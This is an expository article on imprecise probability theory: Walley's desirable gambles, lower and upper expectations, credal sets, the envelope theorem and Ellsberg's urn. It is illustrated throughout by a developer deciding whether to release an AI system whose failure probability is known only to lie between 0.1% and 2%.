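# Imprecise probabilities and betting tests in safety decisions

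## Why use a set of probabilities instead of one

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical theories that represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A person who cannot tell whether the chance of an accident is one in a thousand or one in fifty keeps the whole range and asks which conclusions hold across it. In the statistician Peter Walley's version, the set comes from the bets a person would accept. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a related theory, game-theoretic probability, in which a doubter bets against a forecaster and a large enough win discredits the forecast. Both theories are relevant to safety decisions because people often have to decide whether a system is safe enough before they have enough evidence to determine how likely it is to fail.

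### The basic concepts

An outcome is one of the ways in which an uncertain matter could turn out, such as the colour of the marble that comes out of an urn. A probability distribution gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The expected value of a bet is its average payoff, with each payoff weighted by the probability of its outcome. For a bet $f$ and a distribution $p$,

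$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ runs over the outcomes. Payoffs here come in units of utility, which means that each further unit matters to the person as much as the one before.

A probability can describe a physical property, such as a coin's tendency to land heads, or how strongly a person believes something. In *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models*, the probability theorist de Cooman illustrated belief by asking an audience in Lugano whether he had come by plane, car or train. The journey was over, so nothing about it was left to chance, but his listeners could still be more or less confident of each answer.

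Beliefs ought to change as evidence comes in. A prior is the distribution that a person holds before the new evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the revision: after learning $E$, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ becomes

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose a marble is equally likely to be red, blue or yellow, and somebody who has seen it reports that it is not yellow. The probability that it is red rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2.

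A strict Bayesian holds one probability distribution at a time, updates it by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected value. De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise probability trees*, call such an agent "completely decisive". They say this may look attractive but is not always realistic, because the agent has a best option even when it knows next to nothing.

### Ellsberg's urn

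The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg posed the best-known challenge to using a single probability distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version in which an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets on a single draw from the urn, each of which pays one unit or nothing.

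| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| On blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | from 0 to 2/3 |
| On red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | from 1/3 to 1 |
| On blue or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Offered the top two bets, many people take red over blue. Offered the bottom two, many of the same people take blue or yellow over red or yellow. Each time they go for the bet whose chance of winning they know. Decision theorists call such a bet risky: its outcome is uncertain, but its probabilities are known. A bet is ambiguous if the person knows its probabilities only in part or not at all. (Ellsberg's own usage was a little different. In the passage that Crooked Timber's *Daniel Ellsberg has died* reproduces, ambiguity is a quality of a person's information, "depending on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of information".)

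No single distribution fits this pair of choices. Write $r$, $b$ and $y$ for the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers red to blue must have

$$r > b.$$

If the same person prefers blue or yellow to red or yellow, then

$$b + y > r + y,$$

and taking $y$ from both sides leaves $b > r$. A dislike of risk cannot rescue the choices either, because every bet has the same two payoffs and only the chance of winning differs.

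Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the marble is yellow. By the axioms of Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book became the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the yellow marbles should therefore not affect the choice. Savage was among the people who made choices that violated these axioms and kept those choices after reflection.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and a set of distributions can reproduce it. Let the set contain every distribution in which red has probability 1/3, blue has anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. A person who judges each bet by its lowest expected value then makes both common choices, preferring red (1/3) to blue (0), and blue or yellow (2/3) to red or yellow (1/3). Ellsberg described a milder caution, in which people act as if the worst outcomes were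 somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst. The set alone does not imply caution, because someone who likes ambiguous bets could hold the same set and judge each bet by its highest expected value.

Subjects' avoidance of the ambiguous bets can also be explained without sets of probabilities. People who offer bets usually have a reason to, and sometimes they can fix the odds. If the person who fills the urn wants the subject to lose, it will contain no blue marbles when the subject bets on blue, and no yellow ones when the subject bets on red or yellow. A subject who half expects this will avoid the ambiguous bets even when reasoning from a single distribution, since the contents of the urn now depend on the choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, favour an explanation of this sort, in which subjects bring habits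 from situations where odds can be manipulated into a laboratory where they are not. They also think that calling the choices rational means accepting conduct that most economists would find absurd, such as an aversion to information.

In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve tried to remove the suspicion. They replaced the urn with decks of coloured cards, showed their subjects how they counted out a deck, shuffled it by machine, and had one of the subjects turn over the deciding card. They then varied the share of red cards to find the point at which each subject became indifferent between the bets. A subject who is averse to ambiguity should still want to bet on red when somewhat fewer than a third of the cards are red. Most of the answers were closer to those expected of people who treat the two unknown colours as equally likely. Aversion to ambiguity appeared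 only as a secondary effect, which surprised the experimenters. Their test rejected a statistical model without any aversion at the 10% significance level, but not at the 5% level.

This fits the suspicion explanation, as does an experiment by Pulford, cited by Binmore and colleagues, in which subjects avoided ambiguity more after the experimenter had drawn attention to possible deceit. However, when Binmore and colleagues ran their bets online, where nobody could watch the shuffling, subjects chose in much the same way, though more erratically. Those subjects had almost no money at stake, so their choices may not tell us much. Either way, how people bet on urns seems a poor basis for a theory of how they ought to reason. A better argument for sets concerns evidence.

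### Beliefs that the evidence leaves open

Suppose someone has tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin. A Bayesian can reasonably assign heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, although the first figure rests on a hundred tosses and the second only on symmetry. The philosopher James Joyce describes this as a difference in the weight of evidence, as opposed to its balance. Sets of probabilities show the difference by giving the tossed coin the single value 1/2 and the untossed coin the whole interval from 0 to 1.

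Bayesians reply that a single prior also reflects the amount of evidence, through how far the probability moves when new evidence arrives. Suppose a person starts out treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves the probability of heads from 1/2 to 52/103, or about 0.505. For the untested coin, a single head moves it from 1/2 to 2/3. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this difference doesn't justify a preference for betting on the tested coin, because the two bets have the same expected value on the next toss. Sets of probabilities have a weakness here too. The width of the interval is an unreliable measure of how little evidence there is, because conflicting evidence can also produce a wide interval. For example, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide interval even though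 there is plenty of testimony.

An interval of probabilities can also mean two different things. A person might have a definite degree of belief that is hard to measure. Readers often attribute this view to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of a precise distribution inside a "black box" to which its owner has only indirect access. Alternatively, the person might know their own state of mind perfectly well and judge that the evidence supports no particular number. The philosopher Isaac Levi spent years trying to keep the two apart, and in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* he complained that Bayesians often confuse them. He called the first kind of belief *imprecise* and the second *indeterminate*, and he held that naming a definite number in the indeterminate case can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical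 appendix*). A strict Bayesian can accept imprecision in this sense, but indeterminacy conflicts with the Bayesian ideal. Most later writers have followed Walley and use "imprecise probability" for both.

If a belief is only hard to measure, then one distribution in the set is the person's real one, and a rational person will choose to maximise expected value under it. But the common choices in the urn problem don't maximise expected value under any single distribution. So, as the philosopher Katie Steele has argued, a set can make those choices rational only if the belief itself is indeterminate. The distinction also matters in practice, because more careful questioning of an expert can narrow an interval that comes from poor measurement, but if the interval comes from thin evidence, somebody has to gather more.

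### A release decision

Suppose a developer has trained an AI system and must release it for a trial period, hold it back, or release it with restrictions on who may use it and for what. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the probability of a serious failure during the trial lies between 0.1% and 2%.

The figures are invented, but an interval like this can arise quite naturally. Imagine that a serious failure requires two safeguards to break down, and that separate tests put the probability of a breakdown at 2% for one and 5% for the other. Nobody has tested them together. For any two events $A$ and $B$, the separate probabilities fix the joint one only within bounds:

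$$\max\{0,\; P(A)+P(B)-1\} \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A),\, P(B)\}.$$

If one safeguard fails with probability 2% and the other with probability 5%, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 2%. It is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, if the failures are independent, and 2% if whatever defeats the stronger safeguard always defeats the weaker one too. It is below 0.1% only if one safeguard's failure makes the other's less likely, which the developer may feel able to rule out. An assessor who reports only 0.1% has assumed independence, and testing each safeguard alone cannot support that assumption.

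Now put some payoffs on it. Say that an unrestricted release gains the developer 1 unit if the trial goes well and costs 100 units if there is a serious failure, and that holding the system back is worth 0. With failure probability $p$, the expected value of release is

$$(1-p) - 100p = 1 - 101p.$$

This comes to about +0.90 at the low end of the interval and −1.02 at the high end, with the break-even point just under 1%. So the evidence does not determine whether release is better than holding. A restricted release would gain less and risk less, and its rank may also depend on $p$.

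Averaging over the interval can give different answers for the same system, depending on how the uncertainty is described. If every probability of failure from 0.1% to 2% is equally likely, the average is 1.05%, and release comes out slightly worse than holding. But the same uncertainty can be described as one failure in $N$ trials, with $N$ between 50 and 1,000. If every value of $N$ is equally likely, the average probability of failure is $\ln(20)/950$, or about 0.32%, and release looks clearly worthwhile, with an expected value of +0.68. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits a general argument of this form to the philosopher Jake Chandler and gives a real case from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are inversely related descriptions of much the same thing. A developer who keeps the whole interval does not have to choose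 between the descriptions, but expected value alone may no longer identify a best option, in which case the developer needs another rule for choosing.

### Two lines of work

John Maynard Keynes questioned exact probabilities in 1921, arguing that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. The modern theory of imprecise probability grew mostly out of the work of Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1930s treated a probability as the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams allowed the buying and selling prices to differ, and Levi developed the account in terms of sets of distributions. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined much of this work into a theory of the gambles a person will accept and the lower expectations that follow from them. Another line of work includes Jean Ville's 1939 use of a gambler's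 capital to study randomness and Shafer and Vovk's *Probability and Finance* (2001), which treats probability itself as a betting game. The two groups asked different questions and drew on different traditions, but De Cooman and Hermans established a correspondence between the theories that allows many results from one to be used in the other.

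## Desirable gambles, lower expectations and sets of distributions

In the release example, the developer got its range of failure probabilities, 0.1% to 2%, from separate tests of two safeguards. Walley instead started with the bets a person is willing to accept and worked out which probabilities are compatible with them.

A *gamble* is a bounded payoff, in units of utility, that depends on an uncertain outcome. During the trial period the system either has a serious failure or doesn't, so two numbers describe any gamble on the trial, first the payoff if there is no failure and then the payoff if there is one. For example, (1, −49) is a gain of 1 unit if there is no failure and a loss of 49 if there is one. A gamble is *desirable* to a person who is willing to accept it.

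Suppose a safety assessor accepts the gamble (1, −49), which gains 1 unit if the system works and loses 49 if it fails. If the probability of failure is $p$, the expected value is $(1-p) - 49p = 1 - 50p$, which is negative when $p$ exceeds 2%. Accepting the gamble therefore amounts to judging that $p$ is at most 2%. Also accepting (−1, 999), whose expected value is $-1 + 1000p$, amounts to judging that $p$ is at least 0.1%. Both gambles are equivalent to ordinary bets with tickets that pay 1 unit if the system fails. Selling fifty tickets at 0.02 each gives (1, −49), and buying a thousand at 0.001 each gives (−1, 999).

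### Four axioms and a cone

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of all gambles that a person finds desirable. Write $f > 0$ if $f$ never loses anything and gains something in at least one outcome, and $f < 0$ if it never gains and sometimes loses. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, calls $\mathcal{D}$ coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- If $f < 0$, then $f$ is not in $\mathcal{D}$.
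- If $f > 0$, then $f$ is in $\mathcal{D}$.
- If $f$ is in $\mathcal{D}$ and $c > 0$, then $cf$ is in $\mathcal{D}$.
- If $f$ and $g$ are in $\mathcal{D}$, then $f + g$ is in $\mathcal{D}$.

These leave open whether the zero gamble, which changes nothing, is desirable. De Cooman excludes it, so a desirable gamble is one the person prefers to doing nothing.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two axioms. The scaling and addition axioms are more demanding, and most of the theory's conclusions depend on them. They require anyone who accepts a bet to accept it at any stakes, and anyone who accepts two bets separately to accept them together.

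The scaling and addition axioms also determine the shape of $\mathcal{D}$. Each gamble can be drawn as a point in the plane, with the payoff for no failure on one axis and the payoff for failure on the other. The scaling axiom implies that anyone who accepts (1, −49) also accepts every gamble on the ray from the origin through it. The addition axiom implies that anyone who accepts two rays also accepts every gamble between them. Such a region is called a convex cone.

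For the assessor's two gambles it is easy to work out what lies in the cone. A gamble $(x, y)$ follows from them if

$$(x, y) = a\,(1, -49) + b\,(-1, 999)$$

for some $a$ and $b$ that are not negative. Solving for the two multipliers gives

$$a = \frac{999x + y}{950}, \qquad b = \frac{49x + y}{950}.$$

So the assessor is committed to (5, −200), for which $49 \times 5 - 200 = 45$, although nobody asked about it. The assessor is not committed to (5, −250), for which the same sum is −5. Both numerators are expected values in larger units: $49x + y$ is 50 times the expected value of the gamble when $p$ is 2%, and $999x + y$ is 1,000 times its expected value when $p$ is 0.1%. A gamble is therefore in the cone if its expected value is at least zero at both ends of the range, and hence everywhere in between. (The exception is the zero gamble.)

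The more a person accepts, the wider the cone. In *SOS for bounded rationality* (2017), a character called Alice considers bets on a coin. At one stage she accepts every gamble $(g_1, g_2)$ on heads and tails for which $10g_1 + g_2$ and $g_1 + 10g_2$ are both at least zero, which leaves the probability of heads anywhere from 1/11 to 10/11. By the end she also accepts even bets in either direction, and the cone has opened into the half-plane $g_1 + g_2 \ge 0$. Only one probability, 1/2, is compatible with a half-plane like that. (Her axioms let in the zero gamble, which is why she can accept both sides of an even bet.)

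### Natural extension and sure loss

People state only a few of the bets they would accept. The *natural extension* of a list $\mathcal{A}$ of accepted gambles contains everything that follows from the list by the axioms:

$$\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{A}) = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i f_i \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \lambda_i > 0,\ \text{each } f_i \in \mathcal{A} \text{ or } f_i > 0 \Big\}.$$

*Algebras of Sets and Coherent Sets of Gambles* (2021) notes that, under the convention that the zero gamble is not desirable, this set is coherent exactly when it does not contain zero. It is then the smallest coherent set that contains the list, so it includes only the gambles that the person must find desirable given the list and the axioms. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) points out that if the list has a finite description, a computer can store the whole extension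 as the edges of the cone.

The procedure resembles deduction in logic, and as in logic the starting assumptions can contradict one another. Suppose a colleague persuades the assessor to accept (−1, 24) as well. Its expected value is $-1 + 25p$, so accepting it amounts to judging that $p$ is at least 4%, which can't be true if $p$ is at most 2%. The contradiction shows up as a loss:

$$1.5 \times (-1, 24) + (1, -49) = (-0.5, -13).$$

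The assessor has accepted a combination that loses 0.5 if the trial goes well and 13 if the system fails. Any multiplier strictly between 1 and 49/24, not just 1.5, gives a loss in both outcomes.

A list of accepted gambles incurs a *sure loss* if some combination of them, with nonnegative multipliers, loses at least a fixed amount in every outcome. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, distinguish this from a *partial loss*, in which some combination never gains but need not lose in every outcome. Every sure loss is also a partial loss.

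The test is useful even if nobody exploits the assessor. Failing it shows that some of the judgements must be revised or dropped, though not which ones. With two outcomes, anyone can spot the clash between "at most 2%" and "at least 4%", but with dozens of judgements about many kinds of failure, a search for multipliers may be the only practical way to find a clash. Passing the test shows much less, because an assessor with no evidence at all can put the probability of failure at one in a billion and easily pass. Coherence concerns only the internal side of rationality, which is whether judgements fit together. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, separates this from the external side, which is whether they fit the evidence.

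### Buying and selling prices

Paying a price $\mu$ for a gamble $f$ leaves the buyer with the gamble $f - \mu$. The *lower expectation* of $f$ is the highest price the person would pay for it, and the *upper expectation* is the lowest price at which the person would sell it:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \sup\{\mu : f - \mu \in \mathcal{D}\}, \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \inf\{\mu : \mu - f \in \mathcal{D}\}.$$

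Walley calls the lower and upper expectations $\underline{E}(f)$ and $\overline{E}(f)$ lower and upper previsions, after de Finetti's word for a fair price. The person buys $f$ at any price below $\underline{E}(f)$ and may or may not buy at exactly that price. Selling $f$ for $\mu$ is the same transaction as buying $-f$ for $-\mu$, so $\overline{E}(f) = -\underline{E}(-f)$, and a theory of buying prices also covers selling prices.

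Suppose that releasing the system is the gamble (10, −990). Paying $\mu$ for it leaves $(10 - \mu,\, -990 - \mu)$, which is in the assessor's cone if

$$49(10-\mu) - 990 - \mu \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 999(10-\mu) - 990 - \mu \ge 0.$$

These conditions reduce to $\mu \le -10$ and $\mu \le 9$, so the lower expectation is −10. This negative buying price means that the assessor wants 10 units of compensation to accept the release. Adding them gives (20, −980), which is 20 times the gamble (1, −49). An assessor who already owned the release, with its gains and liabilities, would sell it for 9 units, because the sale gives (9 − 10, 9 + 990), or (−1, 999). The upper expectation is therefore 9. At prices between −10 and 9, the bets the assessor has accepted don't determine whether to buy or sell.

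If a person has prices for all gambles, those prices are coherent exactly when they satisfy three axioms, for all gambles $f$ and $g$ and every $c > 0$:

$$\underline{E}(f) \ge \inf f, \qquad \underline{E}(cf) = c\,\underline{E}(f), \qquad \underline{E}(f+g) \ge \underline{E}(f) + \underline{E}(g).$$

The buying prices of two gambles need not add up to the buying price of their sum, as expected values under a single distribution do. The release gamble (10, −990) has a lower expectation of −10 and its opposite (−10, 990) has a lower expectation of −9, for a total of −19, but the two together are the zero gamble, which is worth exactly 0. The values differ because the worst case for the release gamble is a failure probability of 2%, while the worst case for its opposite is 0.1%.

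Prices that look harmless one at a time can together produce a sure loss. In an example of Miranda's, a television contestant called Jack draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black, and Jack buys it for €5,000. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black, and Jack buys it for €5,500. He spends €10,500 and can't win more than €10,000.

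Prices can also avoid a sure loss and still be incoherent. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes in which a person would pay 0.6 for a bet on any two of them but only 0.1 for a bet on outcome 1 alone. Bets on "1 or 2" and "1 or 3" together cost 1.2. They return 1 whatever happens and another 1 if outcome 1 occurs, so buying both is in effect buying a bet on outcome 1 for 0.2. The stated price of 0.1 is therefore too low given the person's other prices, and natural extension raises it to 0.2.

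### De Finetti's single price

De Finetti required the buying and selling prices to be equal. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) presents the idea as a game in which a subject names a fair price for a bet on each outcome and a bookmaker then chooses who buys and who sells. The rules of probability follow from the need to avoid a sure loss. If a price is negative, the bookmaker makes the subject sell, so the subject pays the bookmaker to take the bet and may also owe the payout. The prices for all the outcomes must add up to 1 because exactly one outcome occurs, so the full set of bets always pays 1 unit. At any other total, the bookmaker could buy or sell the full set at a certain profit.

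The game assumes that the subject will always take one side of a bet or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* describes this as assuming that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory without it. In terms of desirable gambles, de Finetti's subject must accept either $f$ or $-f$ for every gamble other than zero (leaving aside some subtleties about the edge of the cone). Walley's assessor can refuse both (10, −990) and (−10, 990) without violating any of the four axioms.

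De Finetti disliked Smith's paper. According to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011), he and Savage accepted that real people hesitate over some bets, but thought this showed only that somebody had not finished thinking or that an outsider had incomplete knowledge of their opinions. They compared it to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, which lets us put bounds on its area but doesn't imply that any triangle has an indeterminate area. They also found it odd to replace one exact number with two.

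The triangle comparison assumes what is in dispute. A triangle has an area before anyone measures it, but a person who has never thought about the failure rate of a new system may have no exact opinion to measure. Levi called this case indeterminate. The complaint about two exact numbers is harder to dismiss, since 2% is as precise a figure as 1%. But a buying or selling price is a commitment, and a person can make a commitment safer by weakening it. An assessor who isn't sure whether the upper limit should be 1.9% or 2.1% can say 3%, and the only drawback is that fewer conclusions follow. A single fair price can't be made safer this way, because an error in either direction commits the person to bad bets.

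### The envelope theorem

In the running example, the assessor's prices for release match its expected value, $10 - 1000p$, at the two ends of the range: −10 when $p$ is 2%, and 9 when $p$ is 0.1%. The *envelope theorem* generalises this. Prices are coherent if and only if there is a nonempty set $\mathcal{M}$ of probability distributions such that, for every gamble $f$,

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(f).$$

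The largest such set contains every distribution under which all the desirable gambles have an expected value of at least zero. It is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. A set of this kind is called a *credal set*. The assessor's credal set contains every distribution with a failure probability from 0.1% to 2%.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If a person's buying prices are the smallest expected values over some set of distributions, the prices satisfy the three axioms, because the smallest value of a sum is never less than the sum of the smallest values.

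The other half is geometric. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and a price $\mu$ is above $\underline{E}(f)$. Then the point $f - \mu$ is outside the cone of desirable gambles and not on its boundary, so a flat surface through the origin separates it from the cone. This surface corresponds to a list of weights, one for each outcome, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero for every gamble in the cone and below zero for $f - \mu$. No weight can be negative, because for each outcome the cone contains the gamble that pays 1 in that outcome and nothing otherwise, and the weighted sum for that gamble is the outcome's weight. Dividing the weights by their total gives a probability distribution under which every desirable gamble has an expected value of at least zero and $f$ has an expected value below $\mu$.

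So for every price that is too high, some distribution in the credal set shows it to be too high. A price below $\underline{E}(f)$ can't meet the same fate, because then $f - \mu$ is desirable and its expected value is at least zero throughout the set. The smallest expected value of $f$ must therefore be exactly $\underline{E}(f)$. (With infinitely many outcomes the theorem still holds, but, as Miranda's survey explains, the distributions may be only finitely additive: their probabilities add up for finite collections of events and perhaps not for infinite ones.)

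Other sets of distributions can give the same prices as the credal set. A person who is certain that the failure probability is either exactly 0.1% or exactly 2% has the same buying and selling prices as one who also allows every value in between, because an expected value is smallest at one end of the range and largest at the other. Walley concludes that convexity has no practical significance as long as behaviour depends on the set alone. Choosing the closed convex set is a convention that makes the match between sets and prices one-to-one.

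The theorem can also be used in the other direction, to derive prices from a set of distributions based on data, without anyone placing a bet. Quaeghebeur imagines eight blood samples and a cheap test that can't tell group A from group B. The test shows that one sample is AB, two are O and five are A or B. A treatment works with probability 0.5 for group A, 0.6 for B, 0.7 for AB and 0.1 for O. If the sample frequencies are taken as the probabilities, the treatment's expected effectiveness ranges from 0.425, if all five unresolved samples are A, to 0.4875, if they are all B. These bounds are the lower and upper prices.

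### The calculation as a linear programme

When a person has accepted finitely many gambles $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and there are finitely many outcomes, the lower expectation is the solution of a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. One version looks for the worst distribution that the accepted gambles allow:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_\omega p(\omega) f(\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\omega p(\omega) = 1,\;\; p(\omega) \ge 0,\;\; \sum_\omega p(\omega) g_i(\omega) \ge 0.$$

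The other looks for the highest price that the accepted gambles can justify:

$$\text{maximise } \mu \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\omega) - \mu \ge \sum_{i} \lambda_i g_i(\omega) \text{ for every } \omega, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

If the gambles avoid a sure loss, the two programmes have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming. Here, this equality amounts to the envelope theorem.

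For the release gamble, with a multiplier $\lambda$ on (1, −49) and $\kappa$ on (−1, 999), the pricing version has two constraints:

$$10 - \mu \ge \lambda - \kappa, \qquad -990 - \mu \ge -49\lambda + 999\kappa.$$

Taking $\lambda = 20$ and $\kappa = 0$ allows $\mu = -10$, and no higher price is possible. Multiplying the constraint for no failure by 0.98 and the constraint for failure by 0.02, then adding them, gives $-10 - \mu \ge 19\kappa$. Since $\kappa$ can't be negative, $\mu$ can't exceed −10. The weights 0.98 and 0.02 are the worst distribution in the credal set. A reader can therefore check the price by hand, using $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ to show that it is justified and the distribution to show that no higher price is.

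If the accepted gambles incur a sure loss, no distribution satisfies the constraints, and the highest justified price is infinite. In the example with (−1, 24), the assessor is committed to (−0.5, −13) at any stakes, and a large enough multiple of this loss makes any price look justified. Similarly, in logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

De Cooman applies the method to two events when only their separate lower probabilities are known. The resulting lower bound on the probability that both occur is the same as the one from the formula for the two safeguards, so that bound is a natural extension too.

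### What intervals for single events leave out

A safety report might list only a lower and an upper probability for each event. The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the list covers only this type of gamble. With two outcomes, the list loses no information, because one probability fixes the whole distribution. With three or more outcomes, the list may not determine the lower expectations of other gambles.

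Walley's example is a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. Somebody judges that the team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgements form a triangle, whose corners are the first three rows of the table. The probability of a win ranges from 1/3 to 1/2 over this triangle, that of a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and that of a loss from 0 to 1/3. Keeping only these three intervals, without the judgements, enlarges the set of distributions and adds two corners.

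| Win | Draw | Loss | Fits the judgements? | Value of "+1 for a win, −1 for a draw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | No | −1/6 |
| 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | No | 1/6 |

An expected value is smallest at a corner of the set, so only the corners need checking. The gamble that gains 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements, because the person considers a win at least as probable as a draw. Under the intervals, its lower expectation is −1/6. A colleague who saw only the intervals would therefore want compensation for accepting a bet that the person who made the judgements values at no less than zero. The information lost by keeping only the intervals also affects learning. Given that the home team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2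 under the judgements and 2/5 under the intervals.

Intervals alone cannot express the judgement that "a win is at least as probable as a draw". To guarantee it, the lower probability of a win would have to be at or above the upper probability of a draw, which is a much stronger claim. The judgement is easy to state as a gamble. More generally, "A is at least $n$ times as probable as B" means that the gamble which gains 1 if A occurs and loses $n$ if B occurs has a lower expectation of at least zero. Such judgements are common in safety work, where an engineer may be confident that one fault is more likely than another without being able to put narrow limits on the probability of either.

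### Walley's ordering of the models

Walley used examples like this one to argue about which mathematical model should be the basis of a unified theory. He ordered eight models from least to most general.

| Model | What it records |
|---|---|
| Possibility measures | Upper probabilities in which "A or B" gets the larger of the values for A and B |
| Belief functions | Weights on sets of outcomes; an event's lower probability is the total weight on sets inside it |
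| Choquet capacities of order 2 | Lower probabilities that obey an inequality for overlapping events |
| Coherent lower probabilities | The smallest probability of each event over some set of distributions |
| Coherent lower expectations | The smallest expected value of each gamble over some set of distributions |
| Sets of distributions | The distributions themselves, including sets without their boundary |
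| Sets of desirable gambles | Which gambles the person accepts, including those on the edge of the cone |
| Partial preference orderings | Which gambles the person prefers to which |

The inequality for Choquet capacities of order 2 is

$$\underline{P}(A \cup B) + \underline{P}(A \cap B) \ge \underline{P}(A) + \underline{P}(B).$$

Walley's counterexample is a fair coin tossed twice with an unknown connection between the tosses. The inequality also fails for the two safeguards from the release example, which have breakdown probabilities of 2% and 5%, if the developer knows nothing about how the breakdowns are connected. The lower probability that at least one breaks down is 5% and the lower probability that both do is 0, so their sum is less than 2% plus 5%. The Choquet integral, a popular formula for turning lower and upper probabilities into expected values, is reliable only when the inequality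 holds. For the safeguards, it puts the expected number of breakdowns between 0.05 and 0.09. The correct value is exactly 0.07, because the expected number is the sum of the two breakdown probabilities however the breakdowns are connected.

Walley wrote that most of the lower probabilities he had met in applications violate the inequality, while Miranda said in a lecture that an advantage of these capacities is that almost all models in the literature satisfy it. Both can be right, because the literature contains many families of models that theorists defined for their convenient properties, and judgements about real systems need not fit any of them.

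A set of desirable gambles contains information about the boundary of the cone that a credal set lacks. In the two-toss example, the second toss may always match the first, always differ from it, or do anything in between. Suppose a gamble pays 2 for two heads, loses 1 for two tails and pays nothing if the tosses differ. Its expected value is positive under every distribution in the credal set except the one in which the tosses always differ, where it is 0. The lower expectation is therefore 0, and two people with the same credal set can disagree about whether to accept the gamble. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) accordingly describes coherent lower previsions as less powerful models of belief than sets of desirable gambles.

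Walley concedes that one could argue that the disagreement is negligible, but it matters if the two people learn that the tosses matched, an event whose lower probability was 0. The probability of two heads can then be exactly 1/2 or anything from 0 to 1, depending on which gambles on the edge a person had accepted. Lower probabilities of 0 are also much more common than probabilities of exactly 0. They mean only that there is no evidence for an event so far, as is usual for a type of accident that nobody has seen.

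When utilities are fixed, partial preference orderings are no more general than sets of desirable gambles, because preferring $f$ to $g$ is the same as finding $f - g$ desirable. They become more general when values are uncertain too. Walley imagines two people who disagree about which of two states is more probable and which of two prizes is better. Their disagreements cancel out for one pair of options, so they prefer the same one, but they rank the other options in opposite ways. No set of probabilities combined with a separate set of utilities can reproduce only the preference they share.

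*A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) goes further by starting from the judgement that a set of gambles contains at least one desirable gamble, without specifying which. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails can make this judgement about a pair of bets, one on each side at a price of 0.9. A convex set of distributions can't express it, because a convex set that includes both possibilities also includes the distribution of a fair coin, under which both bets lose money on average.

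### Does utility grow in proportion to the stakes?

The scaling and addition axioms are reasonable if payoffs are in units of utility, but real bets pay money. Suppose an assessor owns 5,000 euros, values wealth by its logarithm (a standard way to model aversion to risk) and is sure that the probability of failure is exactly 1%. Accepting (1, −49) in euros changes the expected logarithm of the assessor's wealth by about +0.0001, so the assessor accepts. At a hundred times the stakes, (100, −4,900), the change is about −0.02, and the assessor refuses. An observer who treated euros as units of utility would mistake this aversion to risk for uncertainty about the system and conclude that the assessor thinks the probability of failure could be 2% or more.

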